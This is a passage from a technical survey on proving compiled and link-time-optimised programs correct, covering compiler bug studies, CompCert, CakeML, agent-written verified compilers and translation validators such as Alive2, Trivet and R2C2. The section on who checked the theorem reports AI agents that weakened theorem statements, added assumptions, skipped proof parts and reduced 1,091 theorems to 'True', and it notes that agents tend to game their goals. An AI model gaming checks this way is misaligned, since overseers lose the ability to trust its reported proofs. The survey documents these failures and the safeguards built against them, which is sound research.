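The last case affects the audit as well as the compiler. The same code has different semantics depending on whether overflow is permitted or left undefined, so the set $B(S,x)$ that the auditors approved depends on a compiler setting. If modules come with different settings, the fusion tool has to respect each one, and the auditors have to read each module under the rules that will apply to it. In all three reported cases, the settings varied between files or between compiling and linking, so a project that uses the same settings throughout might never have met these bugs.

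Bug records suggest that interprocedural bugs are serious, though not especially common. *Toward Understanding Compiler Bugs in GCC and LLVM* (Sun, Le and colleagues, 2016) analysed about 50,000 fixed bugs from the two compilers, up to October 2015. GCC's developers had given top priority to 30% of the bugs in its interprocedural component, compared with 14% in the next-highest component and 6% across GCC. Priority reflects how urgently developers wanted a fix, not how often a component fails. The part of GCC that handles C++ had the most bugs, about 22% of the total.

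Sun and colleagues also found that an optimiser bug usually lies in a single *pass*, one of the many steps an optimiser performs in turn. Triggering the bug can still require a combination of functions. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) tested a tool that combines functions into larger programs. The tool led to reports of 66 compiler bugs, nearly half of them miscompilations, whereas testing functions individually found none. The experiment was not specific to link-time optimisation, but it suggests that a compiler's good record on separate modules is weak evidence that it will compile them correctly once merged.

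Researchers are still finding bugs in the kind of transformation that the patient program needs. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) rewrites loops in ways that should not change a program's results, then checks whether the compiled versions produce the same results. A preliminary trial with only four kinds of loop transformation found five incorrect optimisations in GCC and LLVM.

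*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) points out that fuzzers find miscompilations with artificial programs, and that real applications may not contain the code patterns responsible. However, Le and colleagues report that GCC's developers classed four of the 12 bugs as severe enough to block a release. Earlier fuzzers had also found bugs that real programs later ran into. This is some evidence that the bugs matter in practice, but it does not give the probability that a particular application will hit one.

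Wide use helps most with bugs that many programs trigger. Sun and colleagues studied 1,248 GCC bugs introduced by a known change and found that half were discovered within 20 days, but the average was 163 days and the longest took more than nine years. A newly written set of modules may combine functions in a way no earlier program has, so other people's successful builds protect it less.

Proving a compiler correct seems to reduce bugs in its optimiser. Le and colleagues noted that the two program generators behind Proteus had each found hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM but none in the optimiser of CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved it correct.

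## Verified compilers: proving the transformation once

A *verified compiler* comes with a machine-checked proof that, whenever it accepts a source program, its output refines that program. Its developers write the proof once, and it also applies to programs written later, including any new set of modules from an AI.

Write $\mathrm{compile}(S)=F$ if the compiler accepts the source $S$ and produces the program $F$. The theorem is then

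$$\mathrm{compile}(S)=F \;\Longrightarrow\; B(F,x)\subseteq B(S,x)\quad\text{for every } S \text{ and } x.$$

A verified compiler's correctness theorem guarantees that if the source has no undefined behaviour on an input, the compiled program can do only what the source allows. Otherwise the theorem guarantees nothing, so the auditors still have to rule out undefined behaviour such as overflow. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the compiler will accept a program, since it would hold even for a compiler that rejected everything.

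CompCert's version is slightly stronger. It treats a run as a sequence of observable events, such as outputs, and lets the compiled program behave arbitrarily only from the point where the source reaches an undefined operation. A program that prints a line and then overflows must still print that line after compilation.

### Proof by simulation

Developers prove the theorem one pass at a time. Suppose the optimiser has inlined the clipping function, and the part that applies the upper limit looks like this:

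```
1  hi = 1000
2  r = min(raw, hi)
3  sum = sum + r
```

A pass called constant propagation replaces `hi` on line 2 with 1000. Dead-code elimination then deletes line 1, because nothing reads `hi` any more.

To prove a pass correct, developers define a relation between states of the source and states of the output, where a state consists of the current line and the values of all variables. Write $s\sim t$ if source state $s$ and output state $t$ are related. The developers then prove that every step of the source preserves the relation:

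$$s\sim t \ \text{ and }\ s\xrightarrow{\,e\,}s' \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{there is a } t' \text{ with } t\xrightarrow{\,e\,}{}^{*}\,t' \text{ and } s'\sim t'.$$

Here $e$ is the observable event that the step produces, if any, and the star means that the output program may take any number of steps, including none. The starting states must also be related, and related final states must give the same result. By induction, the two programs then produce the same events however long they run.

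For constant propagation, two states are related if both programs are at the same line, all their variables have equal values, and `hi` is 1000 whenever they are at line 2. Line 1 sets `hi` to 1000 in both programs, so the condition on `hi` holds when they reach line 2. There the source computes `min(raw, hi)` and the output computes `min(raw, 1000)`, which are equal because `hi` is 1000. Line 3 is the same in both.

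For dead-code elimination, the states must agree on every variable except `hi`. When the source executes line 1, the output takes no step, and the states remain related because only `hi` changed. Lines 2 and 3 no longer read `hi`, so both programs compute the same values. But if the output is allowed to take zero steps, a source that loops forever through deleted instructions could match an output that finishes. Developers rule this out by defining a quantity that decreases with every unmatched step and cannot decrease forever.

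This argument shows that the output can do whatever the source does, but the theorem needs the converse. The CompCert proof derives it from determinism. If the output program has only one possible next step in each state, it has only one behaviour on a given input, which must be the one already shown to match the source.

Because set inclusion is transitive, the proofs for individual passes combine into one for the whole compiler. CompCert 3.17 has 21 slots for passes on x86-64 processors, as *CompCert4Lean* describes, and every intermediate representation between them has its own formal semantics. Register allocation, which decides which variables to keep in the processor's registers, instead uses an unverified algorithm and a verified checker that examines each result.

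### CompCert and CakeML

CompCert accepts most of the 1999 version of C and generates assembly code for several processor families, including x86, ARM and RISC-V. Its theorem covers the translation from the parsed C program to an internal form of the assembly code, but not the parser, assembler or linker. The first verified version comprised 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years over five years. The part of version 3.17 that *CompCert4Lean* ported has 149,038 lines. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) cites an early breakdown in which 14% of the development was the compiler itself, 10% was specifications, and 76% was proofs and their supporting material.

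CakeML compiles a dialect of the functional language Standard ML. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes its 12 intermediate languages and five target architectures. The compiler's correctness proof, written in the proof assistant HOL4, extends to the bytes of machine code, and its developers used the compiler to compile itself inside HOL4. The theorem allows the machine code to behave differently from the source in one way, by stopping early if it runs out of memory.

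CakeML cannot be compared directly with GCC or Clang because they do not compile ML. For CompCert, the newest figures compare version 3.17 with GCC 15.2, both at optimisation level O2 on an x86-64 processor. The table shows how much longer CompCert's code took to run, calculated from the running-time ratios in *CompCert4Lean*.

| Program | Extra running time with CompCert |
|---|---|
| 29 small test programs (geometric mean) | 26% |
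| SQLite, a database | 1% |
| Zstd, a compression tool | 39% |
| NAB, molecular modelling | 52% |
| LBM, fluid simulation | 54% |
| TeaLeaf, heat conduction | 59% |
| Neutron, particle transport | 119% |

The results for the six larger programs are provisional because they come from single runs on different days. The pattern is still plausible, since GCC has many optimisations for numerical loops that CompCert lacks, and a database spends less of its time in such loops. The typical gap is several times the 5–8% that ThinLTO gained on Clang, so a team that gave up GCC for a proof would probably lose more speed than link-time optimisation had given it.

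Ye and colleagues object that a verified compiler can find only the improvements that its fixed set of passes can express. It will not replace a slow algorithm with a better one. Ordinary compilers have the same limitation, but it is harder to overcome in a verified compiler because each new pass has traditionally needed an expert to write a new proof.

### The Csmith experiment

The best evidence that these proofs prevent real bugs comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers and checked whether the outputs agreed. In one experiment, they used a million programs to test GCC and LLVM releases spanning several years, at a range of optimisation levels.

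"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another. CompCert's bugs were in different places from the other compilers' bugs. Six wrong-code bugs were in a part of the front end that the proof did not yet cover. In one of them, CompCert treated a signed comparison as unsigned and returned 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs produced instructions with an offset too large for the 16 bits available, because CompCert's model of the processor did not include the limit. The assembler rejected those instructions, so they never reached a running program.

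Yang and colleagues found wrong-code bugs in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's verified optimisation passes. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover the faulty part of the front end. By early 2011, about six processor-years of testing had revealed no wrong-code bugs in the development version. CompCert has fewer optimisations than GCC, and so fewer places for bugs, but that alone could hardly explain the difference.

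Csmith wrote each program as a single file, however. It tested the compiler on complete programs, which is also what CompCert's original theorem covered.

### Separately compiled modules

A file that contains only the clipping function is not a complete program. It has no starting point and no input of its own, so $B(S,x)$ has no meaning for it. One might try to treat the functions in other files as part of the outside world, as CompCert treats the operating system. CompCert's theorem assumes that an outside function behaves identically whether source code or compiled code calls it.

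Somebody has to prove that assumption for another compiled module. The module can change the caller's memory or call back into the caller's file. The compiler has also altered the module, perhaps by moving variables from memory into registers. In the small example, if `hi` were a global variable and a function from another file ran between lines 1 and 2, it might change `hi`, and the relation for constant propagation would no longer hold.

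Kang, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, extended CompCert's proof to this situation. Write $S_1\oplus S_2$ for the program that results from linking two modules. For $n$ source modules that link successfully, their theorem is

$$\mathrm{compile}(S_i)=F_i \text{ for each } i \;\Longrightarrow\; B(F_1\oplus\dots\oplus F_n,\,x)\subseteq B(S_1\oplus\dots\oplus S_n,\,x).$$

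They noticed that compiling files separately and then joining them is much like compiling the joined program with an optimiser that has access to less of the code. Most of the old proof therefore still worked, as long as whatever the optimiser inferred from one file remained true in the whole program. The conversion, SepCompCert, took less than two person-months and exposed two bugs that the whole-program theorem had not ruled out. CompCert adopted the approach the same year. However, the $\oplus$ in the theorem is a mathematical operation on programs, and the proof does not cover the ordinary linker that joins the files on disk.

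This theorem lets auditors read the modules as one linked C program without separate compilation invalidating their conclusions. But it requires CompCert to have compiled every module. In *CompCertM*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2020) relaxed this requirement so that C modules could link with handwritten assembly, in which a programmer might write the wipe. In *CompCertO*, Koenig and Shao (2021) gave each module its own semantics, which describes the calls it accepts, the calls it makes and the results it returns. They also formalised how a C call corresponds to a machine-code call, where arguments sit in registers and on the stack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later related source modules directly to assembly modules, so that whoever combines the proofs need not know which intermediate representations a compiler used.

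None of this work fuses modules. A proof that a module works with every possible other module cannot rely on what any one of them does, so a theorem that covers more combinations leaves the optimiser fewer facts to use across module boundaries. A compiler whose proof covers every combination could not delete `foo2` in the LLVM example.

CompCert inlines functions only within a file. It can also delete a private function that the file never uses. If a team combined all its modules into one source file before compilation, CompCert could inline the clipping and averaging functions into their caller. The proof would cover that inlining but not the combining of the files, where private names might clash. CompCert has no pass that merges loops, so the patient program would keep both loops and its second buffer.

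CakeML goes further because it compiles a whole program at once, including its libraries. Early passes remove the ML module structure, and later ones inline small functions and delete unused definitions from any part of the program. This is verified fusion in the sense of the four-step process, but it is not link-time optimisation, because the compiler needs all the source code together and has to recompile all of it after a change.

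Nobody appears to have published a verified link-time optimiser, though the existing theory does not seem to rule one out. A compiler could translate each file separately into an intermediate representation, link the results there, and run proved optimisations on the whole program. The theorem for separate compilation would cover the translation and linking, and a whole-program theorem would cover the optimisations. Someone would still have to prove internalisation correct, including the claim that the linker's list of outside users is complete, and find a design that scales as ThinLTO does.

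### Compilers that AI agents have written

Agents have sharply reduced the labour that such proofs require. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used an agent to prove the correctness of one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq programs. Experts had needed several months to prove a closely related pass. The agent adapted their method under human guidance and finished in about 96 hours. Its proof was 7,800 lines long, compared with 5,300 for the experts' proof. In *CompCert4Lean*, one expert directed agents that ported CompCert's verified core in about six weeks.

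Axon is one of two agent-written compilers that Ye and colleagues cite. Rinard supervised the coding agent Claude Code, which wrote the compiler, its proofs and the definitions of its languages from scratch in 34 days. Lean checked a refinement theorem like CompCert's and a *totality* theorem, which guarantees that the compiler produces output for every well-formed program and so cannot reject everything.

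The other, Solidus, comes from the investment firm Paradigm and compiles Yul, the language in which the standard compiler for Ethereum contracts does most of its optimisation. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* states that the compiled contract is guaranteed to give the same outputs as the Yul program on all inputs. Memory layout and use of *gas*, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, may differ. The work took more than 1,700 hours of agent time, which would have cost about $150,000 at list prices, and no person read or wrote any of the code.

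#### Who checked the theorem

A compiler's correctness theorem can be wrong, like any other specification, and agents have repeatedly got such theorems wrong. When Axon's proofs became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions or left out part of the proof. In *CompCert4Lean*, the code had built without errors, but the first audit found that agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which is trivial to prove.

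Reviewers of *CompCert4Lean* could compare each statement with the original in Rocq, a safeguard that a new compiler lacks. AI agents did most of this comparison, in 11 broad rounds of review. The human expert coordinated them and asked technical questions, but gave technical direction in only three of 1,071 messages. The researchers also compared the two compilers on 18,807 programs at O2 and found identical intermediate code after every stage they checked. This second comparison is good evidence that the agents copied the compiler faithfully, but it does not test the theorem statements.

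For Axon, Rinard looked over about 200 lines defining the source language and 500 modelling the processor, and judged them broadly plausible without attempting a rigorous audit. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes a later test that ran 8,200 random assembly programs both in the model and on a real processor. The test exposed a defect in the model or in the unverified code that prints the assembly on 82% of them. This is not a miscompilation rate, because the programs were random instructions rather than compiler output. But one defect was in the part of the model on which the proofs depended. It compared floating-point numbers as if they were integers, which put negative numbers in the wrong order. The proofs were valid for that model, but the model did not match the real processor. An agent corrected the model and repaired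 the proofs in 36 minutes.

Humans gave Solidus's specification more attention. They decided which changes to the theorem were acceptable, because Paradigm found that agents left to judge this tend to drift or game the goal. Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) describes definitions of the semantics of Yul and Ethereum's virtual machine that had been tested against an official Ethereum suite. Solidus uses a modified version of these definitions. Paradigm calls Solidus pre-alpha, and nobody has audited its code.

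Auditors of a modular source would also have to read such definitions, or trust someone who had. But this needs doing only once per language, and every program written in the language benefits. Two hundred lines add little to an audit if many products share the work.

#### Speed of the compiled programs

Axon's optimised code took 2.18 times as long to run as GNU Fortran's at O2, on average over 24 numerical benchmarks. Part of the difference comes from array bounds checks, which the Fortran versions omitted. Solidus initially produced almost three times as much bytecode as the standard compiler.

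Once the theorem is fixed, agents and strangers can work on speed without anyone reviewing their code for correctness. Paradigm opened Solidus to public submissions. Under the rules in *How it works*, contestants could rewrite any pass or internal proof, but could not change the main theorem or the semantics behind it, or add axioms. Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026) reports that total gas on a private test suite fell by a third between 22 and 30 July 2026. However, Paradigm warned that submissions might exploit gaps in the specification.

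*CompCert4Lean* partly answers the objection about fixed passes. In 24 hours of active work, the model GPT-6 Astra added loop unrolling, instruction scheduling and a pass that keeps execution paths separate so that the compiler can specialise them, and it wrote simulation proofs for all three. The scheduler swaps neighbouring instructions, so its proof has to relate states in which the source has executed one of the pair and the output has executed the other. On the 29 small programs, the new compiler's code ran in 11.7% less time than CompCert's, while GCC's ran in 20.4% less. The model had tuned its choices on those same programs, so the gain on others may be smaller. Compilation took about twice as long as with CompCert.

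These projects have barely addressed module boundaries. Axon's language has no procedures, so a modular program would have to be flattened before Axon could compile it. Solidus treats other contracts as unknown. Its agents spent days trying to prove equivalence for one concrete model of the outside world, until a person suggested proving it for every deterministic model, which was easier. That choice also prevents Solidus from optimising across a call to another contract. Radix, which ten agents built in Lean over a weekend, does inline procedures, but Rinard notes that it runs the result in an interpreter and generates no machine code.

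## Translation validation: checking each output

A verified compiler needs a new proof for every optimisation that its developers add, and no published proof seems to cover a link-time optimiser. *Translation validation* proves nothing about the optimiser and instead checks its output after each run. A successful check establishes refinement for one pair of programs, the source $S$ and the output $F$:

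$$\mathrm{check}(S,F)=\text{accept}\;\Longrightarrow\;B(F,x)\subseteq B(S,x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

The optimiser does not appear in this statement, so it could be GCC or an AI. On the mailing list for the seL4 operating-system kernel, Matt (2015) pointed out that even a random number generator would work if its output happened to pass the check. A bug in the optimiser matters only if it affects the program being optimised, and then the check should fail.

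Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced translation validation in 1998, and Necula applied it to a C compiler in 2000. According to NICTA's 2013 slides, *Translation Validation for seL4*, Pnueli's group wanted a correctness proof that was easier to maintain, and Necula also wanted a practical aid to compiler quality. CompCert's register allocation also uses translation validation.

The checker receives two programs and has to find a proof that they agree. Early validators could do this only if the optimiser left branches and loops unchanged, which would rule out merging the loops of the patient program. One remedy is for the optimiser to supply a hint, such as which output loop corresponds to which source loop. The hint does not have to be trusted, because the validator checks it too.

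### Undefined behaviour and poison in LLVM

LLVM's optimiser relies so heavily on undefined behaviour that a validator requiring equal results would reject many correct optimisations. *Immediate* undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, permits the program to do anything. The milder kind is a special value called *poison*, which is returned by operations such as an addition that must not overflow but does. Poison spreads through any arithmetic that uses it, and it causes immediate undefined behaviour only when the program depends on it, for example by branching on it. The optimiser can therefore move an addition out of a loop to before it without knowing whether the loop will ever run, because an overflow has no effect on the program if nothing uses the result.

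Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement between a source function and a target function, which are the same function before and after optimisation. For every input:

- If the source triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return poison or any other value, but it must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
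- If the source returns a well-defined value, the target must return the same value, again without triggering immediate undefined behaviour.

Suppose a function returns `x + 1 > x`, where `x` is a signed 8-bit number (−128 to 127), and an optimiser replaces the test with `true`. In LLVM, an addition can carry the flag `nsw`, for "no signed wrap", which makes overflow produce poison. Without the flag, 127 + 1 wraps round to −128.

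| Value of `x` | Source with the flag | Source without the flag | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 to 126 | true | true | true |
| 127 | poison | false | true |

With the flag, the rewrite is valid, because a target may return anything where the source returns poison. Without it, the source returns a well-defined `false` when `x` is 127, since −128 is not greater than 127, so the target must also return `false`. The rewrite is therefore wrong, and `x` = 127 is a *counterexample*. GCC bug 60319, the infinite loop, arose from the same difference.

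### From two functions to a formula

The best-known validator for LLVM is Alive2, which works with an unmodified compiler. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, describe how it translates both functions into logical formulas. Each variable becomes a pair, consisting of a value and a flag that records whether the value is poison. In the example with `nsw`, and leaving aside the possibility that `x` is itself poison, the source returns

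$$v_S=(x+1>x),\qquad p_S=(x=127),$$

where $v_S$ is the value and $p_S$ the poison flag. For the target, $v_F=\text{true}$ and $p_F=\text{false}$.

Alive2 then looks for an input that breaks refinement. It passes the question to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true:

$$\exists x.\;\; \neg p_S \wedge (p_F \vee v_S\neq v_F).$$

With the flag, this formula is satisfied only by an 8-bit number other than 127 for which $x+1>x$ is false. None exists, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the rewrite is valid. Without the flag, $p_S$ is always false, and the solver finds $x=127$, which Alive2 reports as the counterexample.

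For real functions, Alive2 also compares the contents of memory and any immediate undefined behaviour. It splits the check into several smaller queries, which are easier for the solver and let it report which condition failed in an error message.

Lopes and colleagues took particular care to avoid false alarms in Alive2, because developers soon ignore a tool that raises them. When Alive2 doesn't support an instruction, it usually treats it as if it could do anything. If a counterexample depends on that approximation, Alive2 lists the unsupported feature instead of reporting a bug.

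### The bugs in LLVM's own tests

LLVM's test suite includes about 36,000 small functions that test optimisations of the intermediate representation. These tests seldom fail, because they typically compare the optimiser's output with the text a developer expected, and so pass even if the developer expected the wrong code. Lopes and colleagues ran the same tests through Alive2 and found 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen of these came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that were bound to fail under such a tool. Excluding bugs that others had already reported, they filed 47 new ones, of which 28 had been fixed by publication.

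One of the 47 bugs involved a sum of four signed 8-bit numbers, $a+b+c+d$. To use fewer instructions, LLVM computed $a+c$ and $b+d$ at the same time and then added the two results, but it kept the `nsw` flag on the new additions. If the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original order gives running totals of 0, 100 and 0, which all fit in 8 bits. In the new order, $a+c$ is 200, which overflows and produces poison. LLVM's developers fixed the bug by dropping the flag.

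Other failures revealed disagreement about what LLVM's language meant. Its `select` instruction chooses between two values, and the written specification did not clearly define how it should treat poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible meanings and found that different parts of the compiler used several of them, which had caused it to miscompile real programs. A validator needs one definition to check against, so they had to help LLVM's developers agree on one. They also contributed to eight corrections to the language reference.

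Correcting an optimisation can make the compiled program slower. *Alive2 Part 2*, by Lopes and Regehr, gives an example in which the source tests `x` and then tests `y` only if `x` is true. LLVM merged this into a single test of `x & y`. When `x` is false and `y` is poison, the source never tests `y`, but the merged version branches on poison. LLVM can repair this with the `freeze` instruction, which replaces poison with an arbitrary ordinary value, but adding too many of these instructions has slowed programs down, mainly because they interfere with other optimisations.

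### Loops, timeouts and function boundaries

Alive2 is a *bounded* validator. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of the loop's body and ignores any run that needs more. Suppose an optimiser wrongly kept the patient program's sum in an unsigned 16-bit variable, which can hold at most 65,535. The sum would be correct for up to 65 readings, but 66 readings of 1000 add up to 66,000. A check with 64 copies of the loop's body would accept this optimisation, although the program handles a million readings.

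Lopes and colleagues tested how much Alive2 misses by running it on 36 LLVM bugs that other people had reported. It detected 29. Of the seven it missed, one involved an infinite loop and another needed about 65,000 loop iterations. It missed the other five because it assumes that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even when the caller has passed it their addresses.

Larger bounds help only if the solver can handle the resulting formulas. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 24,000 pairs of functions while compiling five programs, including the database SQLite. It proved about 22% of the pairs correct and ran out of time on a similar share, while more than half used features it did not support. Extending the solver's time limit from one minute to five produced less than 5% more proofs.

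The most serious limit for fusion is that Alive2 checks one function at a time. This is enough for an optimisation inside a single function, because if every function refines its original, so does the whole program. But suppose the optimiser inlines the clipping function, replacing the call in its caller with a loop. Alive2 treats the original call as a call to an unknown function that might alter memory in any way. Without the body of the clipping function, a validator cannot verify that the two versions of the caller agree.

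The small LLVM example of link-time optimisation is worse, because checking `foo1` on its own would raise a false alarm. The optimiser deletes a test from `foo1` that looks necessary but is redundant, because no remaining function can make the variable `i` negative. Lopes and Regehr therefore skip all interprocedural passes when they run LLVM's tests.

After the optimiser inlines both functions of the patient program, it merges their loops within a single function. A validator like Alive2 could in principle check that merge up to its loop bound, but it could not check inlining, internalisation or the deletion of unused functions, which are the steps that remove the module boundaries.

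This limit probably still holds in 2026. Liao and colleagues, writing in September, say that Alive2 compares a source function with a target function, and their own tool does the same. They criticise Alive2's timeouts, loop bounds and restriction to fixed number sizes, but do not discuss interprocedural passes. Researchers have proposed methods that compare whole programs by relating summaries of their functions, so translation validation is not inherently limited to comparing individual functions.

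### Carrying a proof down to the seL4 binary

A validator can also compare source code with the final machine code. The small kernel seL4 already had a proof, written in more than 200,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, that about 9,500 lines of C code meet a formal specification, but it did not cover the compiler. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) extended the proof to the 11,736 instructions that GCC 4.5.1 produced from the C code.

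They first tried compiling the kernel with CompCert but found the result unsatisfactory. CompCert's proof used a definition of C in Rocq, while the kernel's proof used a different one in Isabelle/HOL, and any mismatch would leave a gap between the two proofs. Such a mismatch is more likely with operating-system code, which sometimes deliberately breaks the rules of standard C. Translation validation let them start from the same definition of C that the kernel's proof used.

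Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* describes the three tools involved, which share a simple language of control-flow graphs:

1. A decompiler translates the machine code into a graph and proves in the proof assistant HOL4 that the graph matches the code. It relies on a detailed formal model of the ARM processor.
2. A second tool translates the C code into the same language, with a proof in Isabelle/HOL.
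3. A custom prover uses SMT solvers to show that the machine-code graph refines the C graph.

The C graph contains checks for undefined behaviour, such as signed overflow, and each failed check leads to an error state. The prover may assume that the kernel never reaches an error state, because the earlier proof established this. In the AI version of the process, the auditors have to supply that assurance.

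At GCC's optimisation level 1, Sewell and colleagues validated every function that the kernel's proof covered. Except for three nested loops, they also validated the start-up code, which the proof had left out. At level 2, the kernel's usual setting, their decompiler handled 98% of the functions, and they validated the vast majority of those without loops. Using level 1 instead made system calls 15–20% slower, a larger difference than the speedup ThinLTO gave Clang, though the programs are very different.

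The method did not cover the kernel's handwritten assembly or the special memory accesses that control hardware, and Sewell and colleagues adjusted the source so that its data structures contained no unused gaps. But the check began with the linked machine code, so it removed the need to trust the assembler and linker, which CompCert's theorem does not cover.

Sewell favored the method mainly for its flexibility, arguing in a 2017 thesis that it can validate many complex transformations without treating each one separately. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, has since built a similar toolchain for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

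The seL4 check did, however, depend on the SMT solvers being right. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes an effort to address this by repeating the argument with more dependable tools. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make Z3, one of the two solvers used in the seL4 work, give wrong answers. They or Z3's developers fixed nearly all the bugs that the project had found in the solver.

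### Proofs written by an AI for each output

A proof assistant has a smaller trusted base than an SMT solver, and its proofs can cover loops of any length. Until recently, a person had to write most of each proof, which made it impractical to prove every output of a compiler correct, but AI systems can now do that work.

Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which validates LLVM transformations in Lean. A program that uses no AI generates the refinement theorem from the source and target functions, writes the routine parts of the proof, such as the cases in which the source returns poison, and leaves gaps for the rest. GPT-5.5 works in parallel on filling the gaps and proposing counterexamples, and Lean checks whichever succeeds first. Trivet rejects a proof if the model has changed the theorem, added an axiom or left a gap. This guards against weakened theorems like those that agents produced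 for Axon and CompCert4Lean.

The test set contained 148 transformations from LLVM's development records or variants of them, half valid and half invalid. Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the invalid ones. In the remaining case, a loop added `x` to a total `n` times, and the optimiser replaced it with the product `x * n`. If `x` is poison and `n` is 0, the loop never runs and returns 0, but the multiplication returns poison. The model failed to find this input in its five attempts.

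A single Trivet proof can cover numbers of every size, whereas Alive2 has to check each size separately. The difference matters even for `x + 1 > x`, where the rewrite that is valid for 8-bit numbers with `nsw` is wrong for 1-bit numbers. A signed 1-bit number can be only 0 or −1, so the bit pattern for 1 means −1. When `x` is 0, the source therefore evaluates −1 > 0, which is `false`, and no overflow occurs.

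Of the 30 valid loop-free transformations with fixed sizes, Alive2 proved 20 within two hours and Trivet proved all 30. Liao and colleagues designed half of these to be hard for a solver, so the result does not show how often Alive2 fails in general. On the 15 easy ones, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes. On the loop-free proofs that the model could complete with or without the generated outline, the outline cut the average cost from $13.23 to $1.47.

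Trivet's support for loops is narrow. The source function must consist of an entry block, a single block that repeats and an exit block, and the target must contain no loop. For these functions, the model finds an *invariant*, a statement that stays true after every iteration, and uses it to prove the result for any number of iterations. Trivet proved all 14 valid cases with loops. But it handles only integer operations and does not model memory, so it could not check the patient program, whose two loops read arrays and become one.

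Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, apply the approach to small but complete programs. Their tool, R2C2, checks whether an AI-translated Rust program refines the original C program. No single existing semantics covers both languages, so R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM's intermediate representation and compares the results. An AI agent then writes the part of the proof specific to the two programs, and Rocq checks it.

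R2C2 needs a way to relate data that C and Rust store differently. A C array might become a Rust vector, which stores its length and a pointer to its contents. The proof treats both as the same abstract list and shows that each step, such as sorting, changes the list in the same way. This technique is also useful for fusion, which often changes how a program stores its data.

R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct (94%), failed on seven, and reported counterexamples for 26. Only three of the counterexamples were genuine. In one, the C program stored a string's length in a 32-bit variable. Given a string slightly longer than $2^{32}$ characters, it processed only the first few, while the Rust program tried to process them all and crashed. The other 23 were false alarms. In these cases the C source had undefined behaviour, but the compiler had replaced it with a specific behaviour. A Rust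 program that behaved differently then appeared to be wrong, although the C source permitted what it did. If auditors read source code but the validator compares intermediate code, the validator can reject a correct artifact for this reason.

On average, R2C2 took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 per program, excluding the seven failures. The median cost was $1.09, but one program with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31. The programs averaged 13 lines. In a larger test, Kim and colleagues validated the functions for writing and reading files in a 312-line image-compression library, which took 7.0 and 12.6 hours respectively.

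R2C2 is closer than Alive2 or Trivet to what fusion requires, because it compares two programs at a single public function and leaves the translator free to reorganise the code behind it. The comparison was still easier than it would be for a fused artifact, because Kim and colleagues turned off loop unrolling and kept many library calls separate so that the two programs had a similar structure. They also had to specify by hand which inputs each function should accept, and their guarantee depends on models of 49 Rust library functions that nobody has proved accurate.

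A team could combine translation validation with link-time optimisation by running the optimiser and then a whole-program validator. The table compares each approach on its own.

| | Link-time optimisation | Verified compiler | Translation validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must trust | The whole compiler and linker | The proof checker, the theorem and the definitions of the languages; for CompCert, also the parser, assembler and linker | The validator, its solver or proof checker, and the definitions of the languages |
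| What it proves | Nothing | Refinement for every program the compiler accepts | Refinement for one output; in Alive2, only up to a loop bound |
| Reach across modules | The whole program, apart from code that the linker cannot inspect | CompCert inlines within a file; CakeML optimises whole programs | Alive2 and Trivet compare single functions; R2C2 compares small programs; the seL4 check covers a linked kernel |
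| Cost per build | Under 7.5 minutes for a Google advertising server with ThinLTO | Compilation only, since the proof already exists | Under a second for easy functions in Alive2; about 23 minutes and $3 for a small program in R2C2 |
| What happens on failure | The compiler may silently produce a wrong program | The compiler rejects the source; an error in the trusted parts can go unnoticed | The validator reports a counterexample or gives up, and the team can keep the unoptimised code; an error in the trusted parts can go unnoticed |

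## Specialising a stack of modules for the common case, with proofs

A translation validator has to construct a proof that a fused program agrees with its source without a record of the optimiser's steps. If the optimiser records each step, a tool can turn that record into the proof. A group at Cornell University did this in the late 1990s for Ensemble, a toolkit for reliable communication within groups of computers, using an optimiser that ran inside the proof assistant Nuprl. In *Building Reliable, High-Performance Systems from Components*, Liu, Kreitz and colleagues (1999) asked whether a system assembled from components can perform as well as a monolithic one, and reported that they had substantially shortened message delays even in a version of Ensemble that was already well optimised.

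Ensemble has a library of more than sixty small modules, or *layers*. Each does one job, such as encrypting messages, putting them in order or resending lost ones. A developer picks the layers an application needs and stacks them, using 10 to 30 in a realistic program. Outgoing messages travel down the stack to the network, and incoming messages travel up an identical stack on the receiving machine. Thousands of stacks are possible, so nobody could optimise them all in advance.

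### What the layers cost
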